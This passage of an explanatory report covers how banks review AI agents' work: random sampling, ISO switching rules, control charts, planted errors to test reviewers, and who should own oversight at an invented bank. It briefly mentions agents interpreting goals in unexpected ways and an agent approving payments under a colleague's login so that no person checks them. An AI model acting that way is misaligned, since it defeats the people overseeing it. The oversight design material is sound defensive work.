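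Studies of AI agents have the same difficulty. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), experts reviewed 300 records of agents doing software tasks. These included all 117 that the researchers' rule had rated high-risk and 171 rated medium-risk, weighted towards those with warning signs. The experts' risk ratings matched the rule's in 92.7% of cases, but the researchers warn against applying that figure to other settings.

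Reviewers shouldn't be able to skip the random items. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes testing whether AI developers understand the work their AI systems produce. Under this proposal, auditors can drop a planned audit when the risk looks low, unless they picked it at random or to cover a particular part of the organisation. The same rule would suit a bank, because if reviewers skip randomly selected closures that "look fine", the sample depends on their judgement of risk and is no longer random.

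### How U.S. Bank stopped looking

The case of U.S. Bank shows what a sample outside the flagged items can find, and how a bank can fail to use what it finds. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, enforces the law on reporting suspicious transactions. According to its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts from its anti-money-laundering software, which limited the number of investigators it needed.

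From 2007, the bank also tested its limits by having investigators review a sample of the transactions that fell just below them, which nobody would normally have looked at. In November 2011, staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions tested over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. The limits were too tight, and some employees wanted to loosen them, but the bank instead stopped the testing in April 2012.

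When the bank later reviewed parts of the period, mostly six-month stretches in 2013 and 2014, it filed 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of suspicious activity that it had missed because alerts were suppressed. As late as 2012, it had only 30 investigators for more than $340 billion in assets. An employee wrote in notes that the number of alerts the bank worked on was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels".

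Of the transactions that the software left alone, the bank sampled only those closest to its limits, so the 50% doesn't apply to all of them. Their closeness to the limits also made them the right ones to check first. Tarnbrook could do the same by sampling payments just under its £5,000 approval threshold and closures that a monitoring model nearly flagged. It would still need its random sample of everything else.

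U.S. Bank's software was conventional, but the incentive to cancel a test that finds too many errors would be the same with an AI agent. Such a test creates work, and the people who would have to pay for that work can often cancel the test. This is one more reason to set thresholds before seeing any results.

### Rules for tightening and relaxing

Factories solved much of this problem decades ago with acceptance sampling, in which an inspector checks a sample from each batch of goods and accepts or rejects the whole batch. The main international standard is ISO 2859-1, most recently published as *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO, 2026). The previous edition (ISO, 1999) already covered data, records and administrative procedures as well as goods, which supports applying the standard to an agent's ledger entries.

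The standard's most useful feature for banks is a set of switching rules, which change the intensity of inspection according to recent results. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* summarises them:

| Current inspection | What happens | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Two out of five or fewer consecutive batches fail | Tightened |
| Normal | A running score of good results reaches 30 | Reduced |
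| Reduced | One batch fails | Normal |
| Tightened | Five batches in a row pass | Normal |
| Tightened | Five batches fail | Stop inspecting and deal with the cause |

Tarnbrook could treat each day's mismatch entries as a batch, check 50, and fail the day if two or more are wrong. At a normal error rate of 1%, about 9% of days would fail by chance, but the chance of at least two failures in five days is only about 7%. If the error rate rose to 4%, 60% of days would fail, and the chance of at least two failures in five days would be 91%. Under tightened inspection, the bank could check 200 entries a day, and after five failures it could take away the agent's permission to post entries.

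A day's sample is too small for rules based on exact percentages. Tarnbrook's thresholds for the mismatch agent were an error rate of 1% for an investigation and 3% for a return to prior approval, but in a daily sample of 50, one error is 2% and two are 4%. Tarnbrook would have to combine about ten days of samples to apply these thresholds. An error rate of 1% would then produce about five errors, and 3% about 15.

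Another option is a control chart, which Walter Shewhart developed for telephone equipment factories in the 1920s. The bank plots each day's error rate and investigates when it goes above a limit, usually three standard deviations above the agent's normal rate. For a normal rate of 1% and 50 entries a day, the limit is 5.2%, so three errors in one day would trigger an investigation. That would happen by chance about once in 72 working days. If the true rate rose to 4%, the bank would start an investigation after about three days on average. Tarnbrook would have to know the normal rate first, and if it calculated that rate while the agent already had a fault, the resulting errors would be counted as normal.

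ISO intends its method for a continuing series of batches from one producer using one production process, with each process inspected separately. A new underlying model is arguably a new process, so an agent that qualified for reduced inspection with the old model should no longer receive it.

The 2026 edition also adds a procedure for skipping randomly chosen batches after consistently good results. Banks should be wary of copying this, because a machine tool usually wears out gradually, while an agent can fail completely overnight after an update. If Tarnbrook wants to save reviewers' time on a reliable agent, it would do better to shrink the daily sample than to skip days, since even five entries would reveal a complete failure.

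Another weakness of rules that relax inspection after good results is that a reviewer who has stopped paying attention will also report a long run of clean samples, and the bank will then reduce the sample. Before it relaxes a check, Tarnbrook should plant some errors and see whether the reviewer finds them.

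## Who should own the review

In Tarnbrook's schedule, "a second person" rebuilds ten credit memos a week and "a person" reviews 300 alert closures a day. The schedule doesn't specify which department these people work for, who could reduce the number of rebuilt memos from ten to five, or who would have to tell the supervisor if the memos had been wrong for a year.

### Four jobs that people call ownership

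Banks often talk about owning the review of an agent as if it were one job, but it combines at least four:

- Checking items. A reviewer reads the memo or the alert and accepts or rejects it.
- Owning the agent. The agent owner is responsible for how well the agent performs and which systems it can enter, and gets it repaired when it goes wrong.
- Setting the cadence. Someone decides that people will check 50 mismatches a day instead of 20, chooses the error rate at which checking increases, and can refuse a request to relax it.
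- Answering for the result. An accountable executive explains the agent's work to the board and the supervisor.

Deciding how often to review is the easiest of these responsibilities to overlook because it often comes with no job title. Investigators at U.S. Bank tested the alert limits well, but apparently nobody who wanted the testing to continue had the power to keep it going.

In a small bank, one person may have to do two of these jobs, and some combinations are worse than others. An agent's owner who also decides how often its work is reviewed can improve its record by having people look at less of that work. If the owner is also the reviewer, every rejection makes her look bad.

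### The business team that uses the output

A lending officer who has visited a bakery knows that it leases its ovens, so she may notice when the agent omits the lease from a credit memo, while nobody in compliance would. Her department also suffers if the loan goes bad, and the bank already employs her. GFMA told the FSB that it may be appropriate for business lines to test and monitor lower-risk uses without the second line. That seems right for an agent like Tarnbrook's mismatch agent, whose errors cost £40 and can be reversed.

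But the business team also saves money by reviewing less. If Tarnbrook's alert team cuts its reviews from six minutes to two, it spends less on salaries this year. A fine for missed money laundering might come five years later, and the whole bank would pay it. So the claim that the team bears the loss is much more convincing for loans than for alerts, and even a lending officer may have a sales target that a rejected memo would make harder to meet.

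This is a good reason not to let the team decide how much checking is enough, but a weaker reason to stop the team from checking items, because the replacement would be someone who has never seen the bakery.

### An independent risk or compliance function

Risk and compliance staff gain nothing when a bank cuts its reviewers. The FSB's draft called for firms to assign monitoring of a deployed system to staff who did not help design or develop it. *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the FSB by the consultancy MSP Advisory, goes further. It would require challengers to have competence, influence and incentives that don't depend on the builder, and any AI system they use as a checker to fail independently of the agent.

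These functions are already short of people with AI expertise, as participants told the Bank of England at its roundtables. Approving Tarnbrook's 300 payments and reviewing its 300 alert closures would take 45 staff hours a day, the work of nearly six full-time employees. A compliance department that routinely approved payments would also become part of the payments process, and someone else would then have to check its approvals.

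Supporters can reply that an independent function can be useful without checking every item. Tarnbrook's compliance staff could reinvestigate 20 closed alerts a week from scratch, which would take three hours and 20 minutes at ten minutes each. At an error rate of 1%, they would find a wrong closure only about once every five weeks, so they should also prepare the planted errors that test the reviewers. The reviewing team can't prepare these because it would recognise its own fakes.

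### A central AI team

Suppose 40 agents run on the same model, and an update makes the model confuse British and American date formats. Each department sees a few odd cases, but a central team that collects everyone's corrections sees the same mistake from all 40 agents on the same morning. The central team's engineers are also more likely to know why it happened.

The FSB's draft has a case study of a global systemically important bank, one of the few dozen whose failure could threaten the world's financial system. The bank at first let different parts of the business develop AI separately, found that approach limiting, and created a central AI group that reports to the chief executive. The group decides which uses come first, coordinates their deployment, and makes sure business lines apply risk, security and compliance standards consistently.

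Those duties conflict. The FSB describes the group as an "enterprise accelerator", and if the chief executive judges the group by how many agents it launches, it has a reason to apply the standards lightly. The group may also be biased without that pressure. *Agent Risk Management*, a blog post written with an AI model, points out that the people who build an agent usually believe it is reasonable because they understand the trade-offs behind it.

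In American Banker's *Digital workers are coming. Managing them is a new challenge*, Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former senior operations executive at Bank of America, says he thinks the people who created an agent should help manage it, since they can fix it when its performance slips. This is compatible with the FSB's position if the builders make the repair and someone else decides whether it worked.

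### A named executive

Many firms record who does what in a responsibility matrix. MSP Advisory objects that matrices "distribute responsibility; they do not concentrate accountability". For uses of AI that could do serious harm, it wants a named executive to accept in writing the risk that remains after controls, before deployment and again at every material change.

The best argument for having an executive with a budget own the review is that she can fund it. If the reviewers need four more colleagues, she can hire them, while the reviewers can't and a compliance officer can only complain. She is more likely to do so if her own name is on the decision.

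But she can't read 1,000 alerts a day, so she will be signing for work she hasn't seen. In a bank with 2,000 agents, spending ten minutes on each would take her more than eight weeks of full-time work. Her signature could easily mean as little as the reviewer's click. In another submission to the FSB, Maria Luz M, writing as an individual, warns of firms assigning accountability on paper while nobody verifies it in operation.

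MSP Advisory limits the executive's signature to high-stakes uses, which keeps the number of signatures manageable. It would also help to show the executive evidence before she signs, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers caught and any checks the bank cut for lack of staff.

GFMA prefers to hold the firm accountable, which protects an individual from becoming a scapegoat for a decision that many people made. But if only the firm is accountable, it can pay a fine with shareholders' money without any manager having a personal reason to prevent the next one. Giving the named executive the power to stop the agent is a better way to address the risk of a scapegoat.

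None of the four candidates should have all four jobs. The business team is best at checking items, and only the executive can answer to the board with any authority over spending. The main dispute is over who decides how often to review. The independent function has the strongest claim to that job because it doesn't benefit from less checking.

### What firms say they do

BNY, an American bank that looks after assets for other institutions, is unusually explicit about who owns each agent. In June 2025 it told the Wall Street Journal that it had dozens of "digital employees" with their own logins, each reporting to a human manager. Some fix weaknesses in software and others validate payment instructions. Each copy of an agent works within a single team, which limits what it can see. BNY's description leaves out who decides how often the manager reviews an agent's work.

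Chabria describes a similar arrangement at the banks he advises, where every agent has a defined job and a human manager whose role is "to very frequently certify that the agent is performing as expected". The FSB's draft reports that some banks certify the agent itself, approving it for use within set boundaries and recording its status in an inventory. Such certificates are only as reliable as the checks behind them, and neither account gives the number of items anyone reads before certifying an agent.

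In a panel discussion that the software company SAS summarised on its blog, Andrea Pohlman of Allianz described the approach as "human in the lead", with people responsible for the final decision even in high-volume insurance claims. Adolfo Lopez of JPMorgan Chase called many of the bank's current uses of AI "assistant or delegative". For American brokers, FINRA's supervision rule requires a registered principal to review transactions, whoever or whatever prepared them.

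Some firms are considering arrangements that would make it even less clear who owns the review. One of Chabria's client banks is thinking of having agents carry out four-eyes checks on high-value payments, so an agent would review a person's work. Castellum.ai, which sells compliance agents, has its agents review their own work. That may catch slips, but an agent that misunderstood a sanctions rule the first time will probably misunderstand it again.

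The most systematic look at governance is *Beware the gap* (Report 798, October 2024) by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial firms' conduct. It covers 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms. They reported 624 uses of AI that affected consumers and were running or in development in December 2023. Of these, 57% were less than two years old or unfinished. Nearly half of the firms had no policy that considered fairness or bias towards consumers. Many relied heavily on suppliers' models, and some of these firms lacked suitable arrangements for managing the risk.

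ASIC found three patterns of governance. Some firms had not yet adapted their arrangements to AI. Others relied on existing frameworks and left much of the work to individual departments. The most mature firms had a central strategy for AI, though the strategy may not have caused the maturity, since a firm that takes AI seriously will probably develop both. ASIC collected its data before agents were common and looked only at uses that affected consumers, so its findings are of little help in working out who checks an internal agent's ledger entries. They do show that AI can spread through a firm faster than anyone assigns responsibility for it.

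### Executives who answer personally

The United Kingdom, Singapore and Australia hold senior managers individually responsible for their part of a financial firm. The United Kingdom's Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Regulators approve the people in the most senior roles, each of whom has a written statement of responsibilities. When a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can take action against her personally if it can show that she didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position.

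An executive can be fined personally over how a firm manages a supplier, as happened at TSB, a British bank. TSB moved its customers to a new IT system in 2018, and many of them could not use their accounts properly. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed the supplier adequately, including getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. The case did not involve AI, but an executive whose payment agent runs on another company's model is in a similar position.

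Singapore's version is softer. MAS's Guidelines on Individual Accountability and Conduct, in effect since September 2021, call on firms to identify the senior managers who run their core functions and hold those managers responsible for their employees' actions and the conduct of the business under them. The payments an agent makes are plainly part of that business, even though the agent isn't an employee.

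Australia's Financial Accountability Regime followed a public inquiry into misconduct at Australian banks. It is binding, and has covered banks since March 2024 and insurers since March 2025. Accountable executives must take reasonable steps to prevent certain serious failures, and firms must hold back part of those executives' bonuses for several years. Maria Luz M contrasts this regime with the FSB's draft, which calls for clear roles but doesn't require a named individual.

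Lawmakers and regulators designed these regimes before agents were common, and nobody has fully worked out how they apply. According to *Agent Risk Management*, the FCA plans no extra rules for AI and points firms to existing frameworks, including senior managers' accountability. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need about AI that could harm consumers. Without such guidance, a manager can't easily judge whether reviewing a daily sample of 50 is a reasonable step.

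Personal accountability gives an executive a reason to pay for review, but it could also lead her to choose a less effective kind. Three hundred signed approvals a day would look better in an enforcement case than a random sample of 50, even if the people who signed caught only one error in seven. Supervisors could correct this by asking executives for the share of errors caught as well as the signatures.

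### "Synthetic employees"

The FSB's June draft ends a long list of controls by suggesting that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* interprets this as mainly about identity, access rights and assigned responsibility. That is a sympathetic reading, and the comparison works well on those matters. A new employee gets her own login, access only to the systems her job requires, a written role and a manager, and she loses the login when she leaves. BNY's arrangement is much the same.

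When the FSB dropped the phrase in October, it warned that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways", as CNA reports.

Agents also differ from employees in ways that affect who should own the review. An employee who approves a fraudulent payment could lose her job, but an agent has nothing to lose, so the bank has to direct any deterrent at the agent's owner. Employees also report each other's mistakes to their manager without being asked, whereas a manager of agents mostly learns of mistakes through her own checks and alarms.

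Unlike clerks, agents also come in copies. If one clerk misreads euro invoices, the clerk at the next desk probably reads them correctly, but 40 copies of an agent will all make the same mistake. This does help reviewers in one way, because a sample from one copy is evidence about the others, provided they use the same version, instructions and kind of data.

The comparison also makes the manager's job sound more feasible than it is. In a hypothetical example from American Banker's article, a manager who used to oversee 300 people now has 30 people and 200 agents. With 300 people, she would have had team leaders who knew the work. If nobody does this for the agents and she spends an hour a week on each, she needs 200 hours a week. Even consultants who use the language of management don't recommend managing agents like staff. Chabria wants managers to give feedback within the day instead of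 once a year, and the AI consultant Andy Winskill, whom the article also quotes, calls for near-daily monitoring.

### What makes a reviewer real

The FSB's draft describes oversight as meaningful when people have the ability, the authority and the incentive to intervene. The EU's AI Act lists competence, training, authority and support. For an internal agent, a bank can turn such lists into four conditions that it can test:

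| Condition | A practical test |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Can she do the task properly without the agent? |
| Time | Does she have enough minutes per item to open the evidence, on the busiest day as well as on an average one? |
| Authority | Can she stop the agent herself, and has the bank rehearsed it? |
| Independence | Does anyone who built the agent, or whose bonus depends on it, decide her pay or promotion? |

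A reviewer who has the authority to stop an agent may still hesitate to use it. Suppose Tarnbrook's payment reviewer sees two misdirected payments at 4.45 on a Friday. Stopping the agent would delay payments to 60 other suppliers until Monday, and she may be wrong. She is far more likely to stop it if the bank has promised that nobody will blame her for a false alarm, and has kept that promise before.

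If a reviewer's manager counts the items she finishes, she will approve quickly, and if he counts her rejections, she will reject good work. The FSB suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. One such measure is how many planted errors she catches, as long as the bank also counts how many correct items she rejects.

MSP Advisory describes a useful way to notice when a checker has stopped checking. In a composite case study, a bank uses one AI system to challenge another and sets upper and lower limits on how often they disagree. The bank reviews the work if they disagree too often, and the challenger if they disagree too rarely. The same rule could apply to people. If Tarnbrook's reviewers normally reject 3% of alert closures but reject only 0.2% one month, the planted errors would show whether they had stopped checking.

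### Agents from suppliers

When a bank rents an agent from a supplier, the people who understand the agent best work for the supplier. GFMA complains that banks often lack the information they need from AI suppliers and the bargaining power to demand it. It favours "shared responsibility" arrangements that divide duties between supplier and bank. The FSB's draft suggests asking whether the supplier will provide its own human oversight, for example when it releases a new version.

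A supplier's staff may be able to tell that a new version works as designed, but not whether a £6,200 invoice from Tarnbrook's cleaning company is genuine. They also want to keep their contract with the bank. Tarnbrook therefore needs one of its own employees to be the agent owner, with the power to switch the product off, even if the agent is only a new feature of accounting software that the bank bought years ago.

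A small bank that can't get information from a supplier still controls what the agent may do. The FSB suggests testing the agent more before deployment, restricting it to low-risk work, or reviewing it more intensively for a time. If none of that reduces the risk enough, the bank can decline to use the agent.

In MSP Advisory's proposal, the executive at its composite bank accepts the risk again whenever the supplier changes the model, which becomes awkward when updates are frequent. With an update every six weeks, she would sign about nine times a year for each agent, or nearly 350 times for 40 agents. If the 40 share a model, it would be more realistic for her to sign one decision per update with a list of the affected agents, and she might be more likely to read it.

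### Agents that staff build for themselves

A bank can't appoint an executive and a compliance officer for every assistant an analyst builds. Some institutions in the FSB's case studies restrict staff to specified AI tools on prescribed platforms, which at least lets them know which assistants exist.

Tarnbrook could let the analyst own her agent while it only reads data and only she uses the results. Once a colleague relies on the output or the agent gains permission to change a record, her head of department should own the agent and someone else should review it. Software can easily detect permission changes, but reliance is harder to detect because it may begin with a colleague asking her to send a spreadsheet every morning.

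The agent also needs its own login. If it uses the analyst's, the records will show that she did everything herself. Worse, it could approve a payment that a colleague's agent had prepared under the colleague's login. The records would then show a maker and a checker, as the four-eyes principle requires, even though no person had looked at the payment. The FSB's draft calls for individual identifiers for agents, which would help to prevent this.

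### Chains of agents across departments

Suppose an agent that opens accounts for new business customers wrongly records the florist from the earlier example as a supermarket. A £9,400 cash deposit is normal for a supermarket, so the agent that handles alerts closes the alert. The reviewer compares the closure with the customer file and finds that they match. She did her check correctly, but the file was wrong because of a mistake in a department she has never dealt with.

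*Agent Risk Management* describes how one agent can treat another's output as true, so that a failure spreads through a process that no one person can see from end to end. A department can also underestimate errors in the whole process if it looks only at its own agent's error rate. If cases pass through four agents that each err independently 1% of the time, about 3.9% of cases will contain at least one error, even though each agent's owner can correctly report a rate of 1%.

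The person who delivers the chain's final result is the best candidate to own the whole chain, because she is the first to hear when the result is wrong. She needs reviewers to trace a sample of finished cases back to the original documents, and she needs the authority to stop an agent in another department. Department heads will resist that authority, so the accountable executive has to grant it beforehand. If the chain crosses two executives' areas, they should agree in writing which of them answers for the final result. Departments that share a single agent should also agree in writing who answers for it, because each might assume that another is checking it.

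### Reviewers who leave

An agent can keep running after everyone who understood it has left. If the owner of the mismatch agent moves to another bank, the agent will keep posting 5,000 entries a day under a name no longer in the staff directory. Tarnbrook could have the software warn the accountable executive on the owner's last day and suspend the agent's permission to post after, say, ten working days without a successor. Every agent should also have a deputy owner to cover the owner's holidays.

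A new reviewer should not start with the smaller sample her predecessor was allowed because of his good results, since she may catch fewer errors than he did. Tarnbrook could plant errors in her work for the first few weeks and keep the sample larger until it knows how many she catches.

In the longer term, the problem is finding new reviewers. Agents mostly take over the work of junior staff, and Peter Piatetsky, Castellum.ai's chief executive, told American Banker that "all the humans get promoted". But today's reviewers can judge an alert because they spent years investigating alerts themselves. If Tarnbrook's four alert reviewers each investigated two alerts a day from scratch, without seeing the agent's answer, the work would take 80 minutes a day in total. They would stay in practice, new staff could learn alongside them, and the bank could compare its reviewers' answers with the agent's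 on 40 alerts a week.

### Who does what at Tarnbrook

The assignments below are illustrative and apply to Tarnbrook, the invented bank. The alert agent is again the hardest case. In many banks the compliance department runs the alert process, so if compliance at Tarnbrook decided how often to review the agent, the agent's owner would be deciding how closely to check her own agent. In the table, operational risk makes that decision instead, and it would also take over the planted errors and reinvestigations. Internal audit isn't in the table because its job is to examine whether everyone listed there is doing theirs.

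| Agent (illustration) | Checks items | Owns the agent | Sets the cadence | Answers to the board and the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts credit memos | The lending officer on each loan; an analyst from another team rebuilds the weekly sample | Head of business lending | Credit risk function | Executive in charge of lending |
| Resolves account mismatches | Accounts staff | Head of reconciliations | Operational risk function | Chief financial officer |
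| Closes or escalates money-laundering alerts | Alert investigators | Head of alert operations, in compliance | Operational risk function | Money laundering reporting officer |
| Releases supplier payments | Payments staff who can't edit suppliers' bank details | Head of payments | Operational risk function | Chief operating officer |
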